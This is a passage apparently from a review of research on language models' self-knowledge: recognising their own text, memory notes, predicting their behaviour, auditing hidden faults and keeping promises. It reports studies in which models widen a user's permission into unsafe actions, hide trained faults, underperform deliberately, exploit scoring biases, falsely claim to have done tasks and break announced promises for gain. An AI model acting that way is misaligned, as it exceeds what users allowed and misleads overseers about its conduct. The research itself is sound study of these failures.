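Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, showed ten models texts written by those same models and asked which model had written each one. The models were right 10% to 11% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although such models had written only 40% of the texts. Only four of the ten models ever named themselves. One of GPT-5's explanations was that GPT-5 had not been released yet. A model with outdated information about which models exist may therefore fail to recognise its own text even if it notices the style.

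Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, examined what lies behind apparent successes. Five models wrote solutions to programming problems. When a model saw a single solution and had to say whether it had written it, balanced accuracy was between 49% and 58%. (Balanced accuracy averages the share of its own solutions that the model accepts and the share of others' that it rejects, so always answering "no" scores 50%.)

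Results looked more impressive when models saw their own solution beside another model's, but they depended on the other model. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked its own solution 84% of the time against DeepSeek-V3 and only 32% of the time against GPT-5. Its solutions were usually longer than DeepSeek's and shorter than GPT-5's. Across 14 such pairings, a model's accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often its own solution was longer. Most of the models seem to have chosen the longer, better documented code as their own.

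Barkhordar and Thapa then removed comments and documentation from the code and standardised its variable names and formatting. Ten of the twelve results they retested fell to around chance. A classifier trained on the code could still tell most pairs of authors apart, so the code contained signs of who had written it, but the models did not use them.

Newer models are much better at identifying a text's author from its style. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested models on stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by 34 models, without giving them a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right laboratory for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For the eight other laboratories, the best accuracy was 35%. Models usually mistook the Chinese model Kimi K3 for Claude.

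This is strong evidence that a current model could often recognise a text as coming from its own family. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon also scored 98% on the same three laboratories, so neither model seems to need special access to its own writing. Claude Fable 5.2 also named the reviewers behind 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews for a machine-learning conference. Perry's problem also arises among copies of a single model. Thousands of copies may be working for different users, and a copy could not tell from style alone which notes came from its own sessions.

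*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests that a model might also recognise its output by comparing the text with its earlier intentions, which remain available in its activations. Outsiders would have less access to these intentions than to the model's style, but the comparison could not help with a note from a conversation no longer in context. For stored notes, the safest solution is for the software to accurately label which system wrote each one.

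### How an agent's memory stores a belief

A system needs to know more about a note than whose it is. The simplest memories store each belief as a flat statement, such as "The station opened in 1874". A later reader cannot tell how confident the model was, or whether the date came from a plaque or a guess. A structured entry can record both the confidence and the source. The table shows how each format might look after the model has read the local history.

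| | Flat note | Structured entry |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Opened in 1878 | Opened in 1878 |
| Alternative | None | Opened in 1874 |
| Scores | None | 1878: 0.70; 1874: 0.25, earlier 0.80 |
| Sources | None | Local history for 1878; guidebook for 1874 |
| Status | None | Both sources still in use |

If someone withdraws the local history, only the structured entry lets a system find the claim that depended on it and return to the earlier score.

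Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, built a memory called BeliefMem that works somewhat like this. It keeps several possible conclusions with a score for each, references to the evidence, and earlier versions. When new evidence supports a conclusion that is already in memory, the system updates its score *p* by the rule

*p′ = min(1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), 0.99)*

where *Δ* is the strength of the new evidence, as a language model estimates it. For example, a score of 0.70 and evidence of strength 0.50 give 1 − 0.30 × 0.50, or 0.85. The cap of 0.99 keeps the system from treating anything as certain.

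The scores in the table follow BeliefMem's rules, which differ from Bayes' rule. A new conclusion enters memory with a score between 0.70 and 0.90, however weak the evidence for it. Evidence for a rival cuts the old conclusion's score to 0.25, even if that evidence is poor. In the earlier example of the adviser, Bayes' rule lowered the probability only from 0.80 to 0.63. BeliefMem also treats each piece of evidence as independent. If the system processed the same page of the local history twice and rated its strength at 0.70 each time, the score for 1878 would rise from 0.70 to 0.91, although the second reading added no new evidence.

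Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are not calibrated probabilities and use them only to rank and update conclusions. This limitation matters more if a system uses its memory to describe itself. A model that reads "0.25" and reports that it used to be 25% sure of 1874 would be repeating the output of an updating rule, and may never have had that credence.

### How a stored conclusion reinforces itself

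Liao and colleagues designed BeliefMem to address what they call self-reinforcing error. Suppose an agent calls an online service several times through its programming interface, API X, and gets no response. The agent stores the note "API X failed" and stops using the service, so it never gets the evidence that would correct the note, even though the service may only have been limiting requests for a few minutes. If the memory also contains "API X may be temporarily limiting requests", the agent has a reason to retry.

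On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that an agent carries out through text, BeliefMem completed 60% of the tasks in its best configuration, compared with 54% for the next best memory system and 22% for an agent without memory. It completed 29% when its multiple conclusions were replaced with single ones. When false conclusions were planted in memory, BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many as a memory that stored single conclusions. These results support keeping alternatives in memory, although they concern beliefs about the world rather than about the agent itself.

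A belief about oneself could reinforce itself in the same way. If an agent notes "I am unreliable on railway dates" after a few bad answers and then declines all such questions, its log will never contain the new answers needed to check the note. The agent would do better to record how many questions it answered and how many it got wrong, since 300 errors in 400 answers is much stronger evidence than three in four.

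### When the evidence behind a note changes

Notes can also remain unchanged after the evidence for them changes. In *When Evidence Changes*, Chu (2026) had Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, each with about 7 billion parameters, extract facts and summaries from real intensive-care records and then list each patient's medications. For each of 13 patients, Chu replaced one medication order with a version that doubled the drug's strength. The table shows how many of these patients' lists then gave the new strength for each model.

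| What the system did after the change | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Read the current documents again | 13 | 13 |
| Rebuilt all its notes | 8 | 9 |
| Rebuilt only the affected notes | 9 | 8 |
| Left the old notes in place | 0 | 0 |

With the old notes in place, both models listed the outdated strength for 8 of the 13 patients. Updating the source document had no effect on a system that read only its notes.

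Repairing the notes did not fully solve the problem. In all 18 cases where a system had rebuilt its notes and still missed a medication's new strength, the model received notes containing the correct figure but left it out of its answer. In 16 of these cases, the model had also omitted the medication before its strength changed, so these omissions often had little to do with revision. When the models reread the documents, they omitted other medications more often. The samples were small, and in a planned follow-up, the advantage of rereading in adopting the new strength was not statistically significant for either model.

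Removing evidence can be easier than replacing it if the software tracks which notes depend on which document. In another experiment, Chu withdrew a document as misfiled, and the systems deleted it and the notes derived from it. None of the 288 medication lists they then produced contained the withdrawn drug. But Chu reports that Shen and colleagues (2026) tested five other memory systems and found that none enforced such withdrawals in every case.

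Correcting every error in an agent's notes may still leave the old belief elsewhere. Foster points out that an agent's beliefs may be spread across its memory, the current context, accumulated summaries and the model's weights. If a model learned the date 1874 in training, deleting the note will not stop it from giving 1874 again.

### Notes that misstate what happened

A model's notes can be wrong from the moment it writes them. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had five Claude models carry out small coding chores, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file. When the model asked for confirmation, the user told it that it didn't need to keep asking. The model then wrote a note for future sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote in one note that the user "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". Of 599 such notes, 93% were rated broader than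 the user's instruction.

These notes affected what the models did later. In simulated high-stakes tasks, Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions in less than 1% of cases without memory and in 66% to 81% with its own notes. Exact transcripts usually led to fewer unsafe actions than notes did, but Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 still took them in 10% to 60% of cases, depending on the model and the type of task. The models therefore drew overly broad conclusions even from an accurate record.

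The same could happen to a record of a model's promises. Suppose "I will stand by 1874 unless you show me a source" became "I stand by 1874" in a note. In the next session, a model that followed the note exactly would reject the local history and report that it was keeping its word.

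## Predicting one's own behaviour

A model that promises to stand by its answer of 1874 "unless you show me a source" is also predicting its own behaviour. Several research teams have tested whether models make such predictions more accurately than outsiders do.

### Predicting a single answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about answers they had not yet given. A model might continue the phrase "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". In a separate conversation, the researchers showed it the same phrase and asked what the second character of its continuation would be (here, "u"). They also asked whether a model's answer would be an even number, or whether it would pick the option that made more money. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

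Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

GPT-4o could have learned to predict its own behaviour by picking up general patterns in its answers from the training examples. To test how well an outside observer could do, models were also trained to predict each other's behaviour.

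| Model being predicted | Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than another model did, so the advantage cannot come from one model being the better predictor overall. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points when predicting itself.

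Binder and colleagues next changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. This training included no questions about how GPT-4o would answer a hypothetical prompt. On prompts where GPT-4o's answer changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. If GPT-4o had relied on a memorised description of its earlier behaviour, its predictions would have matched the old answers more often than the new ones.

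These controls make it unlikely that the models relied only on a record of their behaviour, but they do not show how the models made their predictions. Binder and colleagues suggest self-simulation, in which a model internally works out that it would say "Fuji" and then picks out the second letter. Self-simulation would give a model an advantage over other models, but it requires no knowledge of the model's habits or of why it would say "Fuji". An outsider would also learn little from it, because anyone who can run the model can give it the phrase and read the answer. That takes about as much computation as asking for a prediction, so self-simulation would probably not count as introspection under Song and colleagues' definition.

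Self-simulation would also explain some of the failures. The models could not predict the length of a response, the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. All of these depend on many words that the models had not yet produced.

Models also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether hints or questions such as "Are you sure?" would change their own answers. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5% accuracy. Of these tests, this one comes closest to measuring whether a model will keep its answer of 1874.

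Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could predict it, even without fine-tuning. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to predict, without reasoning, which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning at length. Its predictions matched its eventual choices more closely than its immediate answers to the dilemma did, so it must have done more than simulate its immediate answer.

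However, Naphade and colleagues also found that, in a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, asking for a prediction spread attention more widely across the text of the dilemma. They conjecture that this produces a broader analysis. If so, a model asked for a prediction may simply consider the dilemma more carefully, which would bring its answer closer to the one it reaches by reasoning even if it knew nothing about how it reasons.

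### Describing tendencies learned in training

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) tested whether models know about their broader tendencies. As Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Self-Interpretability*, Betley's team fine-tuned models on examples of, for instance, risk-seeking or risk-averse behaviour. The models could report which tendency they had acquired, even though the examples never described their attitude to risk and the later questions gave no hint of it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes another case, in which a model trained on examples of insecure code could state, "The code I write is insecure."

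The design rules out copying a description from the training examples or the prompt, but it does not show that the model examined itself. Training on risky choices could strengthen an association with risk that affects both the model's choices and its descriptions of itself, which would make the two agree without any self-examination.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports results that fit this explanation. Training a very small set of added weights could make a model describe itself accurately, and adding a single vector to the model's activations reproduced most of the effect. Different tasks also had independent representations, which counts against a single general ability to observe one's own behaviour. A common cause could still support self-knowledge in the weaker sense, as long as the description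 changes whenever the tendency does.

Plunkett and colleagues made the reports harder to get right by accident. They invented 100 decision-makers and had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini choose on their behalf. "Macbeth", for example, chose between flats that differed in five ways, including floor area and ceiling height. A random weight between −100 and +100 determined how much Macbeth cared about each attribute. Macbeth preferred the option with the higher score

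*S = Σ wᵢxᵢ*

where *wᵢ* is the weight of attribute *i* and *xᵢ* is the option's value on that attribute, put on a common scale. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 50 choices for each decision-maker but never showed them the weights.

They then gave each model new choices and worked out from its answers which weights it was using. In separate conversations, they asked it to state those weights. The correlation between stated and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The models could not have guessed the weights from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. When the researchers put the same questions to the models without fine-tuning, the answers correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01 with the weights that the fine-tuned models used.

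The original models had never seen Macbeth's choices, though, so they were uninformed observers. A different model that had studied all 5,000 choices might have estimated the weights just as well. Plunkett and colleagues also accept that fine-tuning the models to use the weights may have taught them to report the weights as a side effect.

When the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the decision-makers, the correlation for the other half rose to about 0.75. Reports also improved for new decision-makers whose preferences the models had to imagine, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. This improvement is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the researchers had not randomised those preferences. A model could use common sense about what Jean Valjean would want in a breakfast cereal to make both the choice and the report.

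### Training models to disclose what they learned

Developers would rather learn about a model's hidden faults than its trivial preferences. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of variants of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, such as downplaying fire risks or always buying the cheapest home. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of added weights, that caused each variant to describe its own behaviour. They also attached the adapter to models with behaviours it had not been trained to report.

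AuditBench is a set of 56 models that have hidden faults and were trained not to disclose them. Given ten guesses per model, an AI investigator with access to the adapter identified the fault 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. In another test, the model had learned dozens of behaviours that exploited biases in an automatic scoring system. It reported 16 of 52 with the adapter and 2 without it, but never stated that it was aiming for high scores.

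The AuditBench models had different behaviours from the training variants and had acquired them differently, so the adapter must have learned more than a fixed list of confessions. However, it often confessed to behaviours it had been trained to report when the model did not have them. A version of the adapter reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses from two models trained to underperform, but also in 15.8% of responses from AuditBench models that had not been trained to do so.

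Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter brings out information that the models already contain, because adding even one fixed vector at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports in a smaller model. They do not claim that the adapter produces introspection as Binder and colleagues define it. An unmodified model may never use the information when it describes itself. Without an adapter, three Qwen models described their trained behaviours correctly less than 10% of the time. The adapter may therefore be more useful as a tool for developers than as evidence about what models know when users talk to them.

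### Are self-descriptions about the model itself?

Blandfort and Pawar used nine evaluations to test models that had no special training. Seven covered demographic bias, factual knowledge, giving in to pushback, cheating for points, misusing tools, lying under pressure and harmful acts such as blackmail. The other two measured how often an airline's customer-service agent broke company policy and how often it passed a customer to a human. They tested six small and medium-sized models, plus three frontier models both with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve entries.

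Each evaluation had many conditions. For pushback, each condition was an academic subject, and the researchers measured how often a model abandoned correct answers in that subject when the user objected. The model had to predict this rate for each subject. A high correlation between the predicted and measured rates would mean that the model could predict in which subjects it was more likely to abandon correct answers. The table shows average correlations across models and evaluations.

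| Information given | Who answered, and about whom | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's record on other conditions | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's record on other conditions | An outside analyst, about the model | +0.28 |
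| The exact test items | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, about themselves | +0.35 |

Models could hardly predict their own behaviour from a description alone. More information improved the predictions, but asking about the model itself did not. When models were given the exact items, the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 was small enough that it could be due to chance. The average of other models' self-reports predicted a model's behaviour better than its own self-reports did.

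The outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, might have predicted better because it was better at reading records. Blandfort and Pawar therefore had each of the six smaller models read the records of all six, including its own. Predictions correlated with behaviour at +0.24 when a model read its own record and +0.25 when it read another's. The records were useful, but models interpreted their own no better than they interpreted those of other models.

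Some low correlations could come from noisy measurements. If a model gives in to 30% of objections and researchers test only 20 objections, they will often measure 20% or 40%. A correct prediction of 30% would then look wrong. The noise ceiling is the correlation that perfect predictions would be expected to reach with such data. Blandfort and Pawar estimated it by simulating the measurements twice and taking the square root of the correlation between the two sets. If the simulated sets correlate at 0.64, for example, the ceiling is 0.8. The ceiling is higher than 0.64 because perfect predictions contain no noise, so only the noise in one set of measurements lowers the correlation.

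The analysis excluded cases where the ceiling was below about 0.71. In the rest, models that saw the exact items reached a median of only 27% of the ceiling when predicting themselves, so noise explains little of their poor performance.

A model also cannot show self-knowledge where every model behaves alike. To estimate how much of the variation was specific to one model, the researchers calculated

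*1 − (r/c)²*

where *r* is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of other models, and *c* is the noise ceiling. If *r* were 0.4 and *c* were 0.8, the result would be 0.75, meaning that other models' behaviour left 75% of the reliable variation unexplained. The actual figure was only about 0.04 for factual knowledge, because models find the same subjects hard. It was about 0.97 where the airline agent could break company policy, so there was plenty for a model to know about itself. Yet self-reports from a description correlated at only +0.01 with how often models broke the policy. That evaluation had just seven test conditions per model, so the result is imprecise.

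After the researchers accounted for other models' behaviour, predictions from the exact items still had a correlation of +0.12 with the model's own behaviour, a small sign that the predictions captured something specific to that model. The researchers note that the correlation could come from reading the items well as easily as from self-knowledge.

Frontier models were not detectably better at describing themselves than smaller ones. On the four evaluations used for this comparison, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for frontier models. The uncertainty range was −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement remains possible.

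### A flattering answer

Models did give different estimates when asked about themselves rather than about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate was harmful, they put their own rate 15 percentage points lower when they saw only a description, and 9 points lower when they saw the exact items. On factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is more exploratory than their main findings.

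The wording of the question may account for some of this bias. When asked what they would do, models often stated a policy, such as "I would not", and gave a rate of exactly zero, but they more often estimated a frequency when asked about AI agents in general. In one comparison, 72% of individual answers about the model itself were zero, against 49% of answers about AI agents in general.

A user who hears "I would never change a correct date just because you insisted" may mistake a statement of policy for a prediction. If asked instead how often a typical AI assistant would change a correct date when a user insisted, the system would give a less flattering answer that, on this evidence, is at least as accurate.

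### One answer and many

Binder and colleagues tested whether models could predict their answer to an individual prompt, while Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models could predict how their behaviour varied across many situations. This difference may explain why the two studies' results seem to conflict.

Blandfort and Pawar also trained models the way Binder and colleagues had. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting its own answers to single prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour across situations barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19. Three other models showed a similar pattern.

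They suggest that when a model reads a prompt, its activations already contain information about its likely answer, so training only has to connect that information to a report. A tendency to give in to 40% of objections, by contrast, exists only across many conversations. Its causes are in the weights, but the figure of 40% may not appear in the activations during any one conversation. The researchers present this as a hypothesis and propose testing it by training a probe to predict a model's rates from its activations.

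### When the record changes the behaviour

A developer could instead train a model on its measured rates, as Blandfort and Pawar did with four models. They gave each model groups of questionnaire items and trained it to state how many of 100 similar questions it would answer with "yes". They then tested how well each model predicted its acquiescence gap, which is how much its agreement with a statement depended on whether it had to say "yes" to agree.

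On new categories of question, the correlation between Llama's predicted and actual gap rose from 0.46 to 0.93, but the training also shifted its actual gap by about 27 percentage points. Gemma's correlation rose from 0.76 to 0.95, while its actual gap shifted by only about 5 points.

A high correlation can hide this kind of shift. If all of a model's rates fell by 27 points, its old rates would still correlate perfectly with its new ones, but every prediction based on the old rates would be 27 points too high.

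Training a model to report its own behaviour can change that behaviour, which Blandfort and Pawar call a fixed-point problem. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model abandons 40 per cent of its correct answers about railway dates when users object without evidence. A developer trains it to report this rate, but the training also makes it more resistant to such objections. Suppose also that training the original model to report a rate of *r* per cent always gives it an actual rate of 10 + 0.5*r* per cent. After each round, the developer measures the new rate and trains a fresh copy of the original model to report that rate instead.

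| Round | Rate the model learns to report | Actual rate after training | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| 2 | 30% | 25% | 5 points |
| 3 | 25% | 22.5% | 2.5 points |

After the first round, the model accurately describes its earlier behaviour. Its reports become accurate about its current behaviour only as the rate approaches 20%, the fixed point of *r* = 10 + 0.5*r*. The rounds converge here because each change in the report changes the behaviour by only half as much. If the behaviour changed by more than the report did, the error would grow with each round. Nobody knows in advance whether a real model's reports will converge.

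Training can also make a model easier for everyone to predict. After Gemma's training, the correlation between its self-reports about demographic bias and its behaviour rose by 0.41. But the correlation between other models' average behaviour and Gemma's also rose, by 0.12, because Gemma had become more typical. Blandfort and Pawar therefore attribute only the remaining 0.29 to knowledge specific to Gemma. Their training did not consistently improve results on the other evaluations.

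Teaching a model to say things about itself can affect behaviour that seems unrelated. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on a few hundred reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Some models learned reactions written as if by someone who believed they were incapable, and others learned reactions that reflected the opposite belief. The first group was about three to six times as likely to say "I don't know" to factual questions that the models had answered correctly.

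### Models that test themselves

A model could also record its own abilities by attempting some tasks and checking the results. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) gave recent models access to the web and coding tools so that they could test their own capabilities.

The models barely changed their estimates of themselves. Most of the changes came from working out when their training data ended and inferring that they must have been released after that date. This inference is reasonable, but it relies on knowledge of AI releases and not on the models' test results.

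Models' initial estimates of their own capabilities were poor too. Recent models underestimated themselves, and Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores on an index of general capability. Without the instructions that chat software normally supplies, models knew which company's model family they belonged to but not their size or version. Variengien suggests that models' ideas about themselves may come more from what their training text says about earlier AI systems than from their own behaviour.

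Variengien describes these as quick experimental results. Blandfort and Pawar's models made better predictions when given their measured rates, so Variengien's results do not show that models are unable to learn from a record. Variengien's models were not given such rates and had to decide what to test, run the tests and revise their estimates accordingly.

### A test across sessions

Some agents now keep notes from one session to the next, so they could build up a record over weeks. A proposal from 2026 sets out how to test whether such a system knows its future behaviour better than an outsider does:

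1. Researchers write questions about what the system will do in specified situations, such as whether it will keep or change an answer when a user objects. They avoid questions where one outcome is much more likely than the other.
2. The system predicts its behaviour. The researchers seal the predictions so that the system can't see them later and simply act to make them true.
3. Outside observers, who do not know the system's predictions, make their own from its past transcripts. They receive more of its history than the system itself carries.
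4. The researchers later put the system in those situations, in new sessions and with the same version of the model. Whoever runs the sessions does not know what anyone predicted.

The score is

*margin = system accuracy − observer accuracy*

Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outside observers can be applied to future behaviour by testing whether a system predicts its own behaviour more accurately than an observer does. Measuring the difference reliably requires many questions. With 100 questions and accuracies near 60%, chance alone could easily produce a difference of seven points.

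The test had not been run when the proposal was written. The proposal put the chance that a system with persistent memory would beat the observers at about 65%, and predicted that the system's advantage would shrink as the interval grew.

Blandfort and Pawar's controls already provide much of the proposed design. They compared models with an outside analyst that had the same record, and scored both against behaviour measured separately from the predictions. They also compared readers, which separated skill at reading a record from self-knowledge. The proposed margin would not separate the two. They did not test systems with memories of their own, wait before measuring the behaviour, or give the observers a fuller history than the model had.

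According to the proposal, a system can predict its future choices only if it has a model of its own tendencies, because it has not made those choices yet. Binder and colleagues' results cast doubt on this. A system asked whether it will keep the answer 1874 when a user objects could work out how it would respond to the objection now and report that. It could then predict its behaviour better than every outside observer, without any memory of earlier sessions.

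Researchers could test whether a system's notes help it predict its own behaviour by having a fresh copy of the same model, without the notes, predict that behaviour too. If the copy did equally well, the notes would have added nothing. If the system did better, researchers could give the copy the same notes and see whether the difference disappeared.

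## Knowing what one is committed to

Knowing what one will do is different from knowing what one is committed to. For example, a model that has promised to keep the date 1874 could correctly predict that it will drop the date when a user insists. Researchers also use "commitment" for at least three different things, and a system could have one without the others.

### Three senses of commitment

People who make a claim become answerable for it and for what follows from it. A model that gives 1874 as the year a station opened is also committed to the view that trains could have stopped there in 1876. If someone challenges the date, the model should defend or withdraw it. The philosopher Isaac Levi distinguished what people's beliefs commit them to from how well they live up to those commitments. People don't work out everything that follows from their beliefs, so they all have commitments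 they don't know about. Robert Brandom compared conversation to keeping score, with each speaker tracking the others' commitments, so a listener may notice a commitment before the speaker does.

Software can track a speaker's commitments. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) describes debates in which each speaker has a list of commitments. Claiming or conceding something adds it to the list, and retracting it removes it.

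An intention or promise is a commitment in another sense, because it settles what someone will do later. Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that someone who intends to catch the nine o'clock train stops weighing alternatives, fits other plans around it, and reconsiders only for good reason. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque gave a formal account for artificial agents in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). Their agent keeps a goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal, that the goal is impossible, or that the reason for pursuing it no longer holds. A promise also involves another person, who can usually release the speaker from it. "I will stand by that unless you show me a source" is a commitment of this kind and includes the condition that would end it.

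Some researchers also use "commitment" for the pull of an earlier answer on later ones, such as Gemma's tendency to keep an answer it could see, even after opposing advice. Even when this pull is strong, a model does not break a promise by changing its answer.

A reader of the transcript can often work out what a model has claimed or promised. The model therefore needs no privileged access to know its commitments, and self-knowledge in the weaker sense may be enough. But the transcript may not show whether the model intends to keep a promise.

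### The gambler's forecast

In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Jean-Paul Sartre describes a gambler who has sincerely resolved never to play again. At the gaming table the next day, he finds that his resolution doesn't stop him and that he would have to make it again. Richard Moran, who holds that people often know what they believe or intend by deciding what to believe or do, uses the example to separate two questions the gambler can ask about himself.

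The gambler can ask what he will do. If he has often made the same resolution and relapsed, the evidence suggests that he will play tonight, and his resolution is just one more fact about him. He can also ask what to do, and his history of relapses does not settle that. If he concludes only "I will probably play", he may be right, but he has predicted what he will do without deciding what to do.

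Forecasts and resolutions also fail in different ways. If the gambler predicts that he will stay away and then plays, his prediction was wrong and he should revise it. But if he had resolved to stay away, the mistake was in his playing, and changing the resolution to match would not correct it.

Forecasts can still help people keep their commitments. A gambler who expects to relapse can leave his money at home, and nobody should promise something they are sure they won't do. But a model that accurately reports giving in to 40% of unsupported objections has not committed itself to anything. If its developer adjusted the figure until it matched the model's behaviour perfectly, only the forecast would improve.

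### An answer the model did not choose

The influence of earlier answers is the easiest of the three kinds of commitment to measure. Marcus Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, studied it in 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Armstrong wrote six yes-or-no questions about each of 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups. The questions about chess included whether it is a sport and whether it is physically demanding.

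Each conversation contained one question, an answer that Armstrong had inserted as the model's own, and a second question about the same thing. Armstrong ran every pair of questions once with "Yes" as the inserted answer and once with "No", so the two conversations differed by a single token. The log-odds of "Yes" to the second question are

*ℓ = log (p(Yes) / p(No))*

and the coupling between the two answers is

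*κ = ℓ after an inserted "Yes" − ℓ after an inserted "No"*

Suppose a model has an 80% probability of calling chess physically demanding after first answering "Yes", and a 50% probability after first answering "No". Using natural logarithms, the coupling is log 4 − log 1, or about 1.39. A positive coupling means the first answer makes the same word more likely as the second answer.

To find what carried this effect inside the network, Armstrong subtracted the model's activations at an inserted "No" from those at an inserted "Yes", then averaged the differences over many questions to get a single direction. Across a range of layers, Armstrong replaced the activations' component along this direction with its average value in ordinary text. This left at most 17% of the coupling in any model, whatever the model's confidence in its second answer. Doing the same with a random direction left between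 75% and 106% in the 19 instruction-trained models.

This is good evidence that one direction accounts for most of the inserted answer's influence. But being influenced by an inserted answer doesn't amount to knowing of a commitment, because the model never chose that answer and might have given the opposite one. Similarly, someone who finds a box already ticked on a form may be influenced by the tick without having agreed to anything.

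The pull also doesn't behave as it would if the models understood what their answers imply. In many models, it was more often negative than positive. Some negative couplings are reasonable, since someone who considers chess a sport may be less inclined to call it mainly a hobby. But an answer's implications don't depend on the role a model is asked to play, and in one version of Qwen3-4B, the share of pairs with positive coupling rose from 12% to 81% when Armstrong told the model to answer as an assistant instead of as a survey respondent.

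The direction may also represent something simpler than "I have already answered yes". When Armstrong removed it in two other Qwen3 models, at least a third of their answers to standalone questions switched between "Yes" and "No". Armstrong concludes that the direction carries part of a model's general disposition to answer yes or no.

The experiment did not require a model to have a second-order representation, such as "I have said that chess is a sport". A model with such a representation could report its earlier answer, detect a conflict with it, or retract it. Armstrong measured only how the first answer changed the second, and noted that answers the models generate themselves might have different effects.

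### Promises without the means to keep them

A system can promise something in good faith only if it knows what it can do. For example, a chatbot that runs only when the user writes cannot send a reminder at nine the next morning. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or software could carry it out.

Researchers gave four open-weight models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, 293 requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning". When the models had no tools and no description of when they would run, 45.9% of their replies failed. They made empty promises in 37.2% of replies and falsely claimed to have done something in 8.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, failed in only 4.4% of its replies. It usually explained that it could not do what was asked, or told users how to do it themselves. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged every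 reply, including its own. People who checked a sample found that it overcounted failures, but even if every disputed case was harmless, the open-weight models failed in at least 31.5% of their replies.

Telling these models when they run and what they can remember reduced their failures from 45.9% to 25.0%. They could not have learned these facts in training, because each developer sets up the software differently. But once told, they used the facts to judge which promises they could make, which is a modest form of self-knowledge in the weaker sense.

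A model may also have the means to keep a promise and not use them. When Tang and colleagues gave the open-weight models a scheduling tool, they still failed to call it for 7.6% of the promises that needed it, excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details. Telling the models when they run did not help here. A stricter instruction to schedule any later action or admit they couldn't do it reduced failures slightly, but it also led the models to decline 8.8 percentage points more of the requests they could have carried out.

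### Promises broken for gain

A system can also understand a promise and break it because it benefits from doing so. Suppose five diners agree to split a bill equally. An expensive dish is worth $10 to the person eating it and costs $8, while a cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each diner gains $3. If one diner switches to the expensive dish, that diner gains $6.80 and the others gain $1.80 each. If everyone switches, each gains only $2.

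In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on this and five other games. They told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked it to choose privately. On average, the models departed from their own announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. They broke their promises 72.9% of the time when doing so could benefit them without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when the benefit came at the group's expense.

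These figures are weak evidence about how models treat their own promises. The researchers assigned the announcements, as Armstrong assigned answers, and the prompt told the models to maximise their outcome. A model that broke its promise may simply have been following instructions.

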